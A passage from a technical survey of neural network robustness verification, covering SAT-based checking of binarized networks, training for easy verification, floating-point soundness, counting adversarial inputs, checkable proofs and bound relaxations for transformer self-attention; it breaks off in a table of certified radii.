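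Earlier verifiers translated each neuron's cardinality constraint into many ordinary clauses. MiniSatCS keeps the constraint whole and counts how many of its literals are known to be true and how many false. For example, suppose a neuron outputs +1 when at least three of its five literals are true. Once three are true, the output must be +1, and once three are false, it must be −1. The solver can also infer literals from the output. If the output must be +1 and two literals are false, the other three must be true. MiniSatCS updates the counts only when a literal changes, so it never rescans the list.

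### Training networks that are easy to solve

A weight of zero removes a literal from the count, so sparse networks are easier to verify. The zeros usually come from ternary quantization, which sets a weight to zero if its underlying real value is smaller than a threshold. In convolutional networks, this mostly zeros weights in the big fully connected layers and leaves the convolutions dense. Zeros in the convolutions would help a verifier more, because a convolution reuses each weight at every position in the image, so a single nonzero weight adds a literal to hundreds of neurons.

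Jia and Rinard's alternative, BinMask, gives every weight a second trainable number. If that number is negative, the weight is zero. Otherwise, the weight is −1 or +1 as before. Training can therefore set a weight to zero independently of its sign. On a small convolutional MNIST network, the two methods set similar shares of all weights to zero, 81% and 84%, but in the first layer ternary quantization set 16% to zero and BinMask 91%. With BinMask, the mean solving time on 40 test images at ε = 0.1 fell from 756 to 0.002 seconds, while accuracy fell only from 97.59% to 97.35%.

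With BinMask alone, the solver took an average of 41 minutes per image on a larger network trained on MNIST for ε = 0.3, and 65% of the images hit the one-hour limit. The neurons' cardinality bounds averaged 148, so the solver had to fix many literals before it could derive anything. Jia and Rinard added a penalty to the training loss for every bound above 5, which cut the average bound to 2.7 and the mean solving time to 0.005 seconds.

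This penalty lowers accuracy more on harder images. Clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) fell from 98.88% to 96.26% on MNIST, but from 53.91% to 35.17% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 network trained without the penalty was more accurate but not robust. At ε = 8/255, the solver certified none of the 40 images tried on it, compared with 20.08% of the full test set for the penalised network.

The last change concerns adversarial training, in which each training step attacks the images with PGD and trains on the altered versions. The sign function gives PGD no useful gradient. The standard workaround treats the function as the identity for inputs between −1 and 1 and sets the gradient to zero outside that range. Attacks based on these gradients are weak, so the network learns to resist only weak attacks. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, a large network trained this way had 22.79% accuracy under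 attack, but the exact verifier certified only 11.13%.

Jia and Rinard instead multiply the gradient by 1 − tanh²(αr), where r is the neuron's input, and reset α at the start of each epoch to the value that makes the attack strongest. This method, which they call adaptive gradient cancelling, raised certified accuracy to 20.08%, with 24.69% accuracy under attack. They then trained on counterexamples that the verifier found for images on which PGD had failed, which raised certified accuracy to 22.55%. The verifier left no image undecided, so the remaining gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack consists entirely of vulnerable images that PGD failed to break. Claims that a BNN is robust because it survives gradient attacks therefore deserve suspicion.

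### Solver or training?

Jia and Rinard ran several solvers on the same networks, so it is possible to separate the two gains. On the large MNIST network trained for ε = 0.3 with BinMask and the bound penalty, the mean solving times were:

- MiniSatCS: 0.005 seconds
- RoundingSat, which handles weighted sums of Boolean variables directly: 0.088 seconds
- unmodified MiniSat, with the counts translated into clauses: 0.242 seconds
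- Z3, a general SMT solver: 0.530 seconds

The new solver is therefore about 18 to 106 times faster here. Adding the bound penalty without changing the solver made verification almost 500,000 times faster, and an off-the-shelf SAT solver takes a quarter of a second on the trained network. The true speedup from the penalty is larger, because many of the slow runs stopped at the time limit.

The choice of solver matters more on networks that are harder to solve. On a large MNIST network trained without attacks, MiniSatCS took 0.66 seconds and MiniSat took 226. Across all comparisons, MiniSatCS was between 1.35 and about 5,100 times faster in mean time, with an average of 40. The training changes also depend on each other. Without the bound penalty, BinMask was no faster than ternary quantization on this large network, and verification took about 43 minutes per image with either.

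Narodytska (2020), in *In Search for a SAT-Friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture*, also changed the architecture and training procedure to make the networks easier for the solver to verify. Using one of the fully connected architectures from that work, Jia and Rinard reached 97.14% accuracy on MNIST with 18,000 nonzero weights, compared with 95.2% and 20,000 in the original. They also verified their network several orders of magnitude faster.

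### Binary and real-valued networks side by side

Jia and Rinard's main experiments use two architectures. The small one has two convolutional layers and one hidden fully connected layer, with about 4,800 hidden neurons on MNIST and 6,200 on CIFAR-10. The large one has four convolutional layers and two hidden fully connected layers, with about 48,000 and 62,000 hidden neurons. Jia and Rinard compared both with real-valued ReLU networks of the same shapes, using results that Xiao and colleagues published in 2019. Xiao's group also trained its networks to be easy to verify, by reducing the number of ReLUs whose sign was uncertain, and used a mixed-integer solver.

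Each cell below gives the binary network first and the real-valued one second. Both groups stopped the solver after 120 seconds. The binary networks had no undecided images, so the undecided column covers only the real-valued ones.

| Test | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Undecided, real-valued (%) | Mean time per image (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1, small | 97.44 / 98.68 | 89.29 / 94.33 | 0.05 | 0.016 / 5.5 |
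| MNIST, ε = 0.1, large | 97.46 / 98.95 | 91.68 / 95.6 | 0 | 0.11 / 157 |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3, small | 94.31 / 97.33 | 66.42 / 80.68 | 1.02 | 0.015 / 7.1 |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3, large | 96.36 / 97.54 | 77.59 / 59.6 | 24.1 | 0.12 / 204 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255, small | 46.58 / 61.12 | 26.13 / 45.93 | 1.86 | 0.027 / 66 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255, large | 47.35 / 61.41 | 30.49 / 41.4 | 9.6 | 0.18 / 366 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255, small | 37.75 / 40.45 | 18.93 / 20.27 | 2.47 | 0.033 / 61 |
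| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255, large | 35.00 / 42.81 | 22.55 / 19.8 | 5.4 | 0.18 / 422 |

The binary networks were 338 to 2,441 times faster to verify. The two sets of times come from separate experiments, and Xiao's group ran its large networks on only the first 1,000 test images, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. EEV spends nearly all of its time building the formula, and its average solving time never exceeds a hundredth of a second.

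The binary network has lower certified accuracy than the real-valued network in six of the eight rows, by almost 20 points in one of them, so Jia and Rinard are generous in calling the two comparable in most cases. The binary network is ahead in the other two rows, which both use large networks, but the real-valued network would overtake it in each if all of its own undecided images turned out to be robust.

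Real-valued networks have also done much better in other work. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues certified 91.95% of MNIST at ε = 0.3 by training with interval bounds. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, real-valued networks trained for certifiability have passed 60%, while the best EEV result is 32.18%, from the small network trained for ε = 8/255. These real-valued networks have different architectures, so the difference can't all be attributed to binarization.

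### Does binarization add any robustness?

Binarized networks are probably not very robust without adversarial training. Jia and Rinard also verified small binarized networks that they had trained without it. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the solver reached a verdict on all 40 test images and found none robust. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, 52% of 40 images were robust, compared with 89.29% of the full test set after adversarial training. Binarized networks seem to need adversarial training for the same reason ordinary networks do.

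How the classifier rounds its input may matter more than the binary weights. Lazarus and Kochenderfer turned every MNIST pixel black or white, trained a BNN with a very simple setup, and verified it with their mixed-integer method in about 0.2 seconds per image. Clean accuracy was 95.6%, and certified accuracy was 88.24% at ε = 0.1 and 61.78% at ε = 0.3, not far below the results for EEV's adversarially trained small networks.

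One explanation is the position of the rounding boundaries. EEV rounds MNIST pixels to multiples of 0.61, so a white pixel of 1 rounds up to 1.22, but 0.9 rounds down to 0.61. A perturbation of 0.1 can therefore change every white pixel in the digit. A single threshold at 0.5 would keep white pixels white at both values of ε. A real-valued network could use the same threshold, so a fair test of binarization would have to give the real-valued network one too.

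Lazarus and Kochenderfer conclude that BNNs are about ten times faster to verify than real-valued networks. Their mean times, timeout rates and certified accuracies for the real-valued MNIST network are identical to those of Xiao's small network, so they seem to have reused Xiao's results rather than run a new comparison. They also tested one property of a controller that helps aircraft avoid collisions. Proving it took 41.4 seconds for a real-valued controller and 5.7 seconds for a binary one with 8-bit inputs, a speedup of about seven times. The paper's reported speedup of about twenty times comes from another binary controller, for which the property was false and the solver only had to find a counterexample.

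In the table, the loss in clean accuracy is one to three points on MNIST, about 14 points on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, and three to eight points at ε = 8/255. Even without adversarial training, the small binary network reached only 55.22% on CIFAR-10, while the real-valued network of the same shape reached 61.12% with robust training.

Fast exact solving makes harder verification problems practical. Jia and Rinard combined their small and large MNIST networks into a classifier that outputs a label only when both agree, so an attacker has to push both networks to the same wrong label. At ε = 0.3, this was possible for 17.21% of test images, compared with 22.41% for the large network alone, and the solver needed only 0.003 seconds per image. Clean accuracy fell from 96.36% to 93.32%.

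### Later solvers and the traffic-sign benchmark

A later paper, *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, reports solving robustness queries nine times faster than earlier methods that also produce machine-checkable proofs. *Scalable Digital Compute-in-Memory Ising Machines for Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) uses an Ising machine, special hardware that searches for the lowest-energy arrangement of many interacting two-valued variables. This suits a problem whose variables are binary.

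The main public test for general-purpose verifiers is a set of traffic-sign classifiers that Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan submitted to VNN-COMP in 2023. They trained three BNNs on photographs of German road signs in 43 classes:

- The first takes images of 64 × 64 pixels, has 1.78 million parameters, and is 96.45% accurate.
- The second takes 48 × 48 pixels, has 905,000 parameters, and is 95.28% accurate.
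- The third takes 30 × 30 pixels, has 1.01 million parameters, and is 81.54% accurate.

Only the third network is purely binary. The other two include batch normalization, which adds 2,368 and 832 real-valued parameters. They also take larger images, so the accuracy gap can't be attributed to those parameters alone.

The benchmark has 45 instances, which combine three images for each of three networks with five values of ε (1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 colour steps). Each instance has a time limit of 480 seconds. The benchmark tests whether a tool can handle sign functions at this scale. Nine images are too few to estimate the networks' certified accuracy well, even if a tool solves every instance.

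Many tools don't attempt the binarized network benchmark. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) list it in the extended track, which is for benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants voted to include in the main track. Marabou, the tool to which Amir and colleagues had added rules for the sign function, did not enter it in 2024. The organisers' statistics for 2026 place it in the main track. Five of the thirteen tools (α,β-CROWN, vibecheck, PyRAT, n2v and SuperSimple) entered every benchmark that year, including this one. Other tools, such as Bright, support only ReLU networks.

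### When rounding breaks a proof

Verifiers usually prove statements about real numbers, but the deployed network runs on a computer that rounds. Suppose a network returns label A when 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.6 is above zero, and label B otherwise. The exact result is zero, so the label should be B. In double precision, adding from left to right gives about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the network returns A. Adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives exactly zero, so it returns B. Software libraries and processors add in different orders, so the same network can give different labels on different machines.

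According to Jia and Rinard, exact verifiers for real-valued networks do not try to model floating-point arithmetic soundly, because doing so would make the problem far harder. In a separate paper, *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, they used the unmodeled rounding errors to construct adversarial examples for networks that an exact verifier had declared robust. Because these errors are tiny, the attack needs inputs where the top two scores are almost equal, but an attacker can search for such inputs.

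Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, show that earlier implementations of verifiers based on Lipschitz constants are also unsound, in ways that an attacker can exploit. One cause is power iteration, a common method for estimating how far a matrix can stretch a vector. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives a Lipschitz constant that is too small and a certified radius that is too large. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language that checks a program against a formal specification. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) deals with rounding in the deployed network.

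Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that satisfied the stated constraints only within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that one tool could then correctly prove a property while another returned an accepted counterexample to it. Because of this, the rules since 2026 require a counterexample's input to satisfy the constraints exactly, and the organisers run the network themselves to check the output. If the output violates its constraints by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but its answer doesn't count as evidence against tools that proved the property.

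That allowance suits ReLU networks better than binarized ones. A tiny rounding error usually stays small in a ReLU network, but in a binarized network it can push a sign neuron's input across zero. The neuron's output then changes by 2, and the final scores can change by far more than 10⁻⁴. This can happen in the two traffic-sign networks with real-valued batch normalization.

A fully binarized network that runs with folded thresholds avoids the problem, because a computer adds small whole numbers exactly in any order. For the proof to apply to the deployed program, the program must also compare the final scores as whole numbers.

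The input needs the same care, because EEV's rounding step divides each MNIST pixel by 0.61, and a pixel near a rounding boundary could round up or down. This isn't a problem for ordinary 8-bit images, since the boundaries fall at 77.8 and 233.3 on the scale from 0 to 255, between whole pixel values. A program could also store the result for each of the 256 values in a table.

Mixed-integer solvers and the linear-programming solvers inside SMT methods typically use floating-point numbers even when the network doesn't, so rounding errors can still affect their results. A SAT solver avoids rounding errors because it works only with true and false, though a bug in its code can still produce a wrong answer.

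## Can a verifier count the inputs that fool a binarized network, and can its answers be checked?

A robustness query checks whether an adversarial input exists, and for small binarized networks one usually does. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) posed 960 such queries about digit classifiers in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications*, and Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) later found that 835 of them have an adversarial input. A yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish a network that fails on one input in a million from one that fails on half of them. Quantitative verification aims to count the inputs in the perturbation set that the network gets wrong.

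If the inputs are binary, the perturbation set is finite, so the adversarial inputs can be counted. The Boolean formula for a robustness query describes these inputs exactly, and a program can count them by counting the formula's solutions, which is called model counting. With real-valued inputs there would be infinitely many solutions, and the verifier would have to measure a volume instead.

### A count by hand

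Take a neuron that outputs "true" when at least three of its five inputs are true. In the original input, x₁, x₂ and x₃ are true and x₄ and x₅ are false, so the output is true. The attacker may flip at most two inputs. There is one way to flip none, five ways to flip one and ten ways to flip two, so the perturbation set has 16 members.

The output changes when fewer than three inputs remain true. A single flip changes it if it hits one of the three true inputs, which gives three adversarial inputs. Two flips change it only if both hit true inputs, which gives three more. The neuron therefore fails on 6 of 16 inputs, or 37.5%.

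In a full network, the formula also contains extra variables, such as the running totals inside each cardinality constraint. Some compact encodings allow an extra variable to be either true or false for the same input, so a naive count includes that input twice. Baluta and colleagues' tool, NPAQ, avoids this by counting only distinct settings of the input variables. They proved that this count is correct for their encoding.

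They also proved that the counting problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any Boolean formula. Random sampling is a faster alternative when failures are common. But if only one input in a billion fails, finding one failure takes about a billion samples on average, and estimating the rate well takes many more.

### Estimating a count with random parity constraints

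NPAQ uses an approximate counter called ApproxMC, which randomly cuts down the set of solutions until few enough are left to list. The counter picks each input variable with probability one half, then flips a coin to decide whether an odd or an even number of the picked variables must be true (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting*). Each solution satisfies this parity constraint with probability one half, so each constraint removes about half of the solutions. For any two solutions, whether one satisfies the constraint is independent of whether the other does, which keeps the number of remaining solutions close to its average.

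The counter adds constraints until fewer than a threshold number of solutions remain. If c solutions remain after m constraints, the estimate is c × 2ᵐ. In the hand example, the constraint "an odd number of x₁ and x₂ are true" keeps four of the six solutions and gives an estimate of 8. Requiring an even number keeps two and gives 4, while requiring x₁ to be true keeps three and gives the correct answer, 6. Because single estimates vary this much, the counter repeats the procedure with new constraints and returns the median.

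The user chooses how close NPAQ's estimate should be to the true count, and with what probability. By default, the estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with a probability of at least 80%, which takes a threshold of 73 and nine rounds. If the formula has fewer than 73 solutions, the counter lists them all and the count is exact.

Baluta and colleagues reduced MNIST digits to 10 × 10 black-and-white images and trained networks on them. The networks had 70 to 400 hidden neurons and were 76% to 88% accurate. Including queries about fairness and hidden triggers, the team ran 1,056 counts with a limit of 24 hours each, and 1,025 finished. More precise counts took longer. For one fairness query, tightening the error factor from 1.8 to 1.1 raised the time from 20 minutes to almost nine hours.

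On the largest network, an average of 13% of the images within two flips of a test image were adversarial, compared with 39% of the images exactly five flips away. The 39% average covers only 13 of the 30 test images because the other 17 counts timed out.

These perturbation sets are small enough to check by brute force. A 100-pixel image has 5,051 variants with at most two pixels flipped and about 75 million with exactly five flipped. A modern graphics processor could run such a small network on all of them within a minute. NPAQ is more useful for the other queries, which cover up to 2⁹⁶ inputs.

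The estimates are also too imprecise to support one of the conclusions drawn from them. Baluta and colleagues compared networks with and without adversarial training, and in 11 of 16 comparisons the network without it had fewer adversarial inputs within two flips. They took this as support for earlier claims that plain binarized networks are more robust. But each estimate can be off by a factor of 1.8 in either direction, and the averages they compared differ by at most a factor of 1.9. These comparisons are therefore weak evidence against the large benefit of adversarial training that Jia and Rinard measured exactly.

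### Counting exactly with decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram represents a set of inputs as a graph. Each node stands for one variable and has one edge for true and one for false, and every path ends at "in the set" or "not in the set". Merging identical parts of the graph can make it very compact. To count the inputs in the set, a program works backwards from the ends and computes how many inputs lead from each node into the set. This takes time proportional to the number of nodes.

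A single neuron has a small diagram because the diagram only needs to track how many literals have been true and how many false so far. For the five-input neuron, nine nodes in a 3 × 3 grid are enough. Each true literal moves the path down a row, and each false one moves it across a column. The third literal of either kind settles the output. In general, "at least k of n" needs at most k(n − k + 1) nodes. A limit on the number of flips is also a cardinality constraint, which in the example requires at least three of x₁, x₂, x₃, not-x₄ and not-x₅ to be true.

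Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *BDD4BNN*, build the diagram for a whole network one block at a time:

1. Build a diagram for each neuron in the block, restricted to the inputs that can reach the block.
2. Add a variable for the neuron's output and require it to match the neuron's result.
3. Combine the diagrams of all the neurons with "and".
4. Remove the block's input variables, which leaves the set of outputs the block can produce. This is the input set for the next block.

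The tool then joins the blocks and produces one diagram per label. Subtracting the count for the correct label from the size of the perturbation set gives the number of adversarial inputs. The other diagrams show which wrong labels those inputs receive. In one network, every adversarial input within two flips of a certain handwritten 1 was classified as a 2.

The diagram grows sharply in the third step because it must track the running totals of all the neurons at once, while each neuron's own diagram tracks only one. In the worst case, the sizes of the individual diagrams multiply. With no limit on flips, a network with 16 inputs and 32 hidden neurons took less than a second. One with 36 inputs and 25 hidden neurons took three hours and required 153 million nodes, and one with 64 inputs exceeded the eight-hour limit.

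Limiting the flips helps a great deal. The times below are averages over the images that finished, out of ten.

| Inputs | Neurons in each hidden layer | Up to 2 flips | Up to 4 flips | Up to 6 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.25 s | 109 s | 4.9 h (5 timed out) |
| 100 | 100, 50 | 2 s | 24 min | none finished |
| 784 | 30, 50, 50, 50 | 5.5 s | 6.6 s | 4 min |
| 784 | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 12 s | 17 s | 3.1 h (1 timed out) |

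The number of neurons per layer matters more than the number of pixels. In *Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) later spread the work over several processor cores, but their largest networks still had 200 hidden neurons. EEV can determine whether an adversarial input exists for networks about 300 times that size.

Zhang and colleagues also ran NPAQ on 120 of their queries. BDD4BNN finished all 120 and NPAQ finished 115. BDD4BNN was between 5 and 1,340 times faster on average, depending on the network and the number of flips. According to BDD4BNN's exact counts, 89 of NPAQ's 115 estimates (77%) were within the promised factor of 1.8. This is below the promised 80%, but the shortfall is small enough to be chance.

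Exact methods can also produce wrong numbers. For one network, Zhang and colleagues report that an average of 97.08% of the images within four flips were adversarial. They also report that the share at that distance was at most 3% for four of the ten starting images, which would keep the average below 68%. At least one of these results must be wrong, and a reader cannot tell which without repeating the computation.

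### Proofs that another program can check

Anyone can confirm an adversarial input by running the network, but when a solver reports that none exists, the user must either trust the solver's code or check a proof. Modern SAT solvers can write such a proof as a list of clauses, each of which follows from earlier ones by simple steps, ending with the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. EEV's solver cannot write such a proof because the standard proof formats have no step for reasoning about a whole cardinality constraint.

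In *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, Yang and colleagues add that step, both to the proof format and to CryptoMiniSat, a solver that already handled parity constraints. In their example, a neuron's output x₄ is true exactly when at least two of x₁, not-x₂ and x₃ are true. The formula also requires the following:

- x₄ is false.
- x₁ or not-x₂ is true.
- not-x₁ or x₃ is true.
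- An odd number of x₁, not-x₂ and not-x₃ are true.

The proof that no solution exists runs as follows:

1. Since x₄ is false, at most one of x₁, not-x₂ and x₃ is true. This gives two new clauses, "not-x₁ or not-x₃" and "x₂ or not-x₃". The proof lists each one with a reference to the neuron and to the clause that makes x₄ false.
2. If x₃ were true, the new clauses would make x₁ false and x₂ true, which violates "x₁ or not-x₂". So x₃ is false.
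3. The clause "not-x₁ or x₃" now makes x₁ false, and "x₁ or not-x₂" then makes x₂ false.
4. Of x₁, not-x₂ and not-x₃, exactly two are true. That is an even number, which contradicts the last requirement.

A second program adds references to the earlier lines that each step needs, and a third checks the steps. To check a step about a neuron, the checker assumes that the new clause is false and confirms that the neuron's constraint then cannot hold. Only the checker has to be correct, and its developers proved that it is, down to the machine code. A mistake in either of the other programs can at worst produce a proof that the checker rejects. While building the system, Yang and colleagues found such a bug in their own solver. The solver reversed some constraints without updating how it tracked their inputs, so it drew false conclusions.

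An approximate count needs a longer certificate. For each round, the certificate contains the number m of parity constraints, at least 73 solutions that satisfy the first m − 1 constraints, and every solution that satisfies all m. The checker tests each listed solution, and a proof like the one above shows that the second list is complete. Each round needs one such proof, so the default settings require only nine, however many solver calls it took to find m.

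The checker confirms only that the counter ran correctly. Tan and colleagues proved separately, in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, that the method gives good estimates, and this proof doesn't have to be repeated for each run. In the process they found a missing condition in the original pen-and-paper proof, a slight bias in ApproxMC's random bits and a bug in CryptoMiniSat's handling of parity constraints.

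The guarantee requires the random bits to be truly random, and even then a valid certificate leaves up to a 20% chance that the estimate is outside the promised range. The guarantee fails if someone tries many random seeds and publishes only the most favorable count. The proofs also start from the formula, so they cannot detect a mistake in translating the network into it, such as keeping "at least" when γ is negative.

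Yang and colleagues tested both systems on the 960 robustness queries. For the 125 queries with no adversarial input, their solver found a proof every time and the checker confirmed 124 within the time limit. They compared this with two existing combinations:

- CaDiCaL with the checker cake_lpr, which use ordinary clauses, certified 77. The new system was 9 times faster on the queries that both certified.
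- RoundingSat with the checker VeriPB, which work with weighted sums, certified 67, although RoundingSat had solved 123. The new system was 18 times faster.

The new system certified counts for 827 of the 960 queries. The baseline, ApproxMCCert with the checker CertCheck, certified 41. It uses the same counting method but translates every neuron into clauses. The reported 218-fold speedup is an average over only the queries that both systems certified, of which there are at most 41.

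Most of this gain comes from the certificates. Each listed solution must include a value for every variable, and translating neurons into clauses adds a huge number of variables. Without certificates, the gap is much smaller, as the new method counted 868 queries and ApproxMC counted 770.

### What a low count means

Dividing the count by the size of the perturbation set gives the probability that the network fails on an input drawn uniformly from that set. This failure rate can be useful when errors are random. *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (2020), a survey, suggests that a few counterexamples seem acceptable for neural networks but not for conventional programs.

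However, attackers use gradient attacks and SAT solvers to search for adversarial inputs directly instead of drawing inputs at random, so the rarity of these inputs may not slow them down much. An image with 784 black-and-white pixels has about 3 × 10¹⁴ variants that differ from it in at most six pixels. If only one in a billion of them fools the network, there are still about 300,000 adversarial images, and an attacker needs only one. Only a count of zero rules out an attack, and an exact count of zero is a robustness certificate.

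The share of adversarial inputs can fall when the attacker is allowed more flips. In the hand example, three of the six inputs within one flip are adversarial, or 50%, compared with 6 of the 16 within two flips, or 37.5%. If four of the neuron's five input bits start out true instead of three, the count within two flips is still 6 of 16, but no single flip can fool the neuron, so only this starting point has a certificate for one flip.

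A uniform count can also be misleading about ordinary images. Baluta and colleagues trained networks with a hidden trigger, a small pattern meant to make the network return a label of the attacker's choice. In one network, the trigger worked on 77.70% of the test images containing it, but on only an estimated 0.19% of all possible images containing it. Few of those possible images look like handwritten digits. A weighted count could give more weight to more likely images, but Baluta and colleagues leave that to future work.

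## Why do bounds become loose inside self-attention?

Transformers have real-valued weights and activations, so the counting methods for binarized networks don't apply, and verifiers again use linear relaxations and zonotopes. These methods work well for layers that multiply the input by fixed weights. A self-attention layer also multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, and bounds on such products loosen quickly as the perturbation grows.

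### What attention computes

A transformer that classifies text first turns each word of a sentence into a vector, called its embedding. (Many transformers split rare words into several pieces, or tokens, and embed each piece.) The n embeddings form the rows of a matrix X. An attention head multiplies X by three trained weight matrices to get queries Q, keys K and values V, and returns

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V,

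where d is the length of each query. Row i of QKᵀ holds one score for each position j, the dot product of query i and key j. Softmax exponentiates the scores in a row and divides by their sum, so scores of 1 and 0 become weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The output at position i is the average of all the values, with these weights.

A transformer layer runs several heads in parallel, adds the result to its input, and passes each position separately through a small feed-forward network. It also applies layer normalization, which subtracts the mean μ of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation σ. Unlike in batch normalization, μ and σ depend on the input, so a verifier can't treat them as constants.

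Four steps therefore combine quantities that all change with the input:

- the product of queries and keys
- the softmax, which divides each exponential by a sum of exponentials
- the product of attention weights and values
- the division by σ in layer normalization

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) presented the first verifier for transformers in *Robustness Verification for Transformers* and named two difficulties. Cross-nonlinearity means multiplying or dividing two uncertain quantities. Cross-position dependency means that the output at each position depends on the input at every position.

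The second difficulty makes the first one worse. Suppose an attacker can change one word in a 32-word sentence. In the first layer, only that word's query and key are uncertain, so only one of the 1,024 scores in each head, the word's score with itself, is the dot product of two uncertain vectors. The attention weights then spread the change to every position, so from the second layer on, all 1,024 scores are dot products of two uncertain vectors.

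### Two planes for a product

Let x lie between a and A, and y between b and B. Since x − a and y − b are never negative, their product isn't either. Multiplying out (x − a)(y − b) ≥ 0 gives a lower bound on xy, and (x − a)(B − y) ≥ 0 gives an upper bound:

xy ≥ bx + ay − ab

xy ≤ Bx + ay − aB

Each bound is a plane over the box of possible (x, y) pairs. Shi and colleagues proved that no other bounding plane lies closer to xy on average over the box. Computing the planes requires only the four endpoints of the x and y intervals, so it takes almost no time.

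The lower plane lies below xy by (x − a)(y − b). This gap is zero along two edges of the box and largest at the opposite corner, where it equals the width of x times the width of y. Its average over the box is a quarter of that.

Starting from the opposite corner gives a second, equally good pair of planes:

xy ≥ Bx + Ay − AB

xy ≤ bx + Ay − Ab

If a verifier could use whichever lower plane is higher at each point, the largest gap would be a quarter of the product of the widths. Let w be that product, and let s and t be the positions of x and y within their ranges, scaled from 0 to 1. The two gaps are st·w and (1 − s)(1 − t)·w. Since s(1 − s) and t(1 − t) are at most 1/4, the product of the gaps is at most w²/16, so the smaller gap is at most w/4. Both gaps equal w/4 at the centre of the box.

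Suppose x and y each vary by up to r in either direction. Both widths are then 2r, so the largest gap is r² with two planes and 4r² with one. For r = 0.1 these gaps are 0.01 and 0.04, and for r = 0.2 they are 0.04 and 0.16. In the first layer, r is proportional to the radius ε of the perturbation set, so doubling ε quadruples both gaps.

By comparison, the linear relaxation of a ReLU on [−r, r] has a largest gap of r/2, which only doubles when r doubles. Products are therefore easier to bound than ReLUs when the ranges are narrow and harder when they are wide. The later layers of a deep transformer are likely to have wide ranges, because every relaxation widens the ranges used by the next one.

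The errors also add up within a score. With queries of length 64, each score sums 64 products and divides by 8, so the lower plane is on average 8r² below the true score. This gap is 0.08 for r = 0.1 and 2 for r = 0.5. The softmax exponentiates the score, which turns an error of 0.08 into a factor of 1.08 and an error of 2 into a factor of 7.4.

### When both factors come from the same word

The planes that bound the product xy treat x and y as independent, although a word's query and key are both computed from the same embedding. In the simplest case, x and y are equal. If x lies in [−1, 1], then x·x lies in [0, 1], but interval arithmetic allows one factor to be −1 while the other is 1, so it returns [−1, 1].

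The planes can give even looser bounds than intervals. With y = x, the first upper plane becomes x − x + 1 = 1, which is exact. But the first lower plane becomes −2x − 1, which falls to −3 at x = 1, and the second becomes 2x − 1, which falls to −3 at x = −1. These bounds are loose because the verifier uses the fact that y = x only after choosing a plane that holds over the whole square box, including points like (1, −1) where the factors differ. Averaging the two lower planes cancels the x terms and gives −1, the same as the interval bound.

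### Forward through attention, backward elsewhere

CROWN's backward pass cancels more shared terms than a forward pass would. Suppose a neuron h has loose bounds and two later neurons compute p = h + 1 and q = h. The backward pass rewrites p − q as h + 1 − h = 1. A forward pass bounds p and q separately, so it combines the upper bound of one with the lower bound of the other and gets a range instead of a single number.

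Going backwards through attention is expensive, however, because each position leads back to all n positions. For a transformer with m steps, Shi and colleagues count on the order of m²n² matrices of coefficients. Their algorithm switches direction at the attention layers to avoid this:

1. For every query, key and value, it stores a lower and an upper bound that are linear functions of the perturbed words' embeddings.
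2. It replaces each product in a score by the planes above and substitutes the stored functions. This bounds every score by linear functions of the same embeddings.
3. It bounds the exponential from above by the straight line between its endpoints and from below by a tangent. It adds up the exponentials, bounds the reciprocal of the sum, and multiplies.
4. It uses the planes again to multiply the attention weights by the values.
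5. For later layers, it works backwards as CROWN does, stops at the nearest attention layer, and inserts the functions stored there.

Outside attention, each position is calculated separately, so a backward pass from position 5 involves only that position. The number of matrices falls to the order of m²n if few words are perturbed. This condition is needed because the stored functions grow with each perturbed word.

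On networks with a quarter of the usual hidden size, trained on Yelp reviews, the mixed algorithm certified an average ℓ2 radius of 0.946 in 26 seconds. Working backwards throughout gave 0.947 in 140 seconds, and working forwards throughout gave 0.599 in 12 seconds. The mixed algorithm was nearly as precise as the fully backward method and took less than a fifth of the time.

Step 3 also loosens the bounds. The lower bounds on the exponentials must stay positive because their sum goes into a denominator, so the tangent must touch the curve at a score less than 1 above the lowest possible one. If a score ranges from 0 to 4, the tangent reaches only about 10.8 at 4, where the exponential is 54.6. The steps also treat a softmax's inputs as more independent than they are, a weakness that *GaLileo* and other later methods address with refined softmax bounds.

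### Certified radii by depth

Shi and colleagues trained transformers with one to three layers to classify text as positive or negative. Yelp contains customer reviews, and SST (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank) contains sentences and phrases labeled by sentiment. For each dataset they took ten correctly classified test sentences of at most 32 words, perturbed one word at a time, and searched for the largest radius the verifier could certify. The table gives average ℓ2 radii. The last column is the distance to the nearest vocabulary word that changes the label when it replaces the original.

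| Dataset | Layers | Clean accuracy (%) | Radius, interval bounds | Radius, Shi and colleagues | Nearest label-changing word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 91.5 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.483 | 1.005 |
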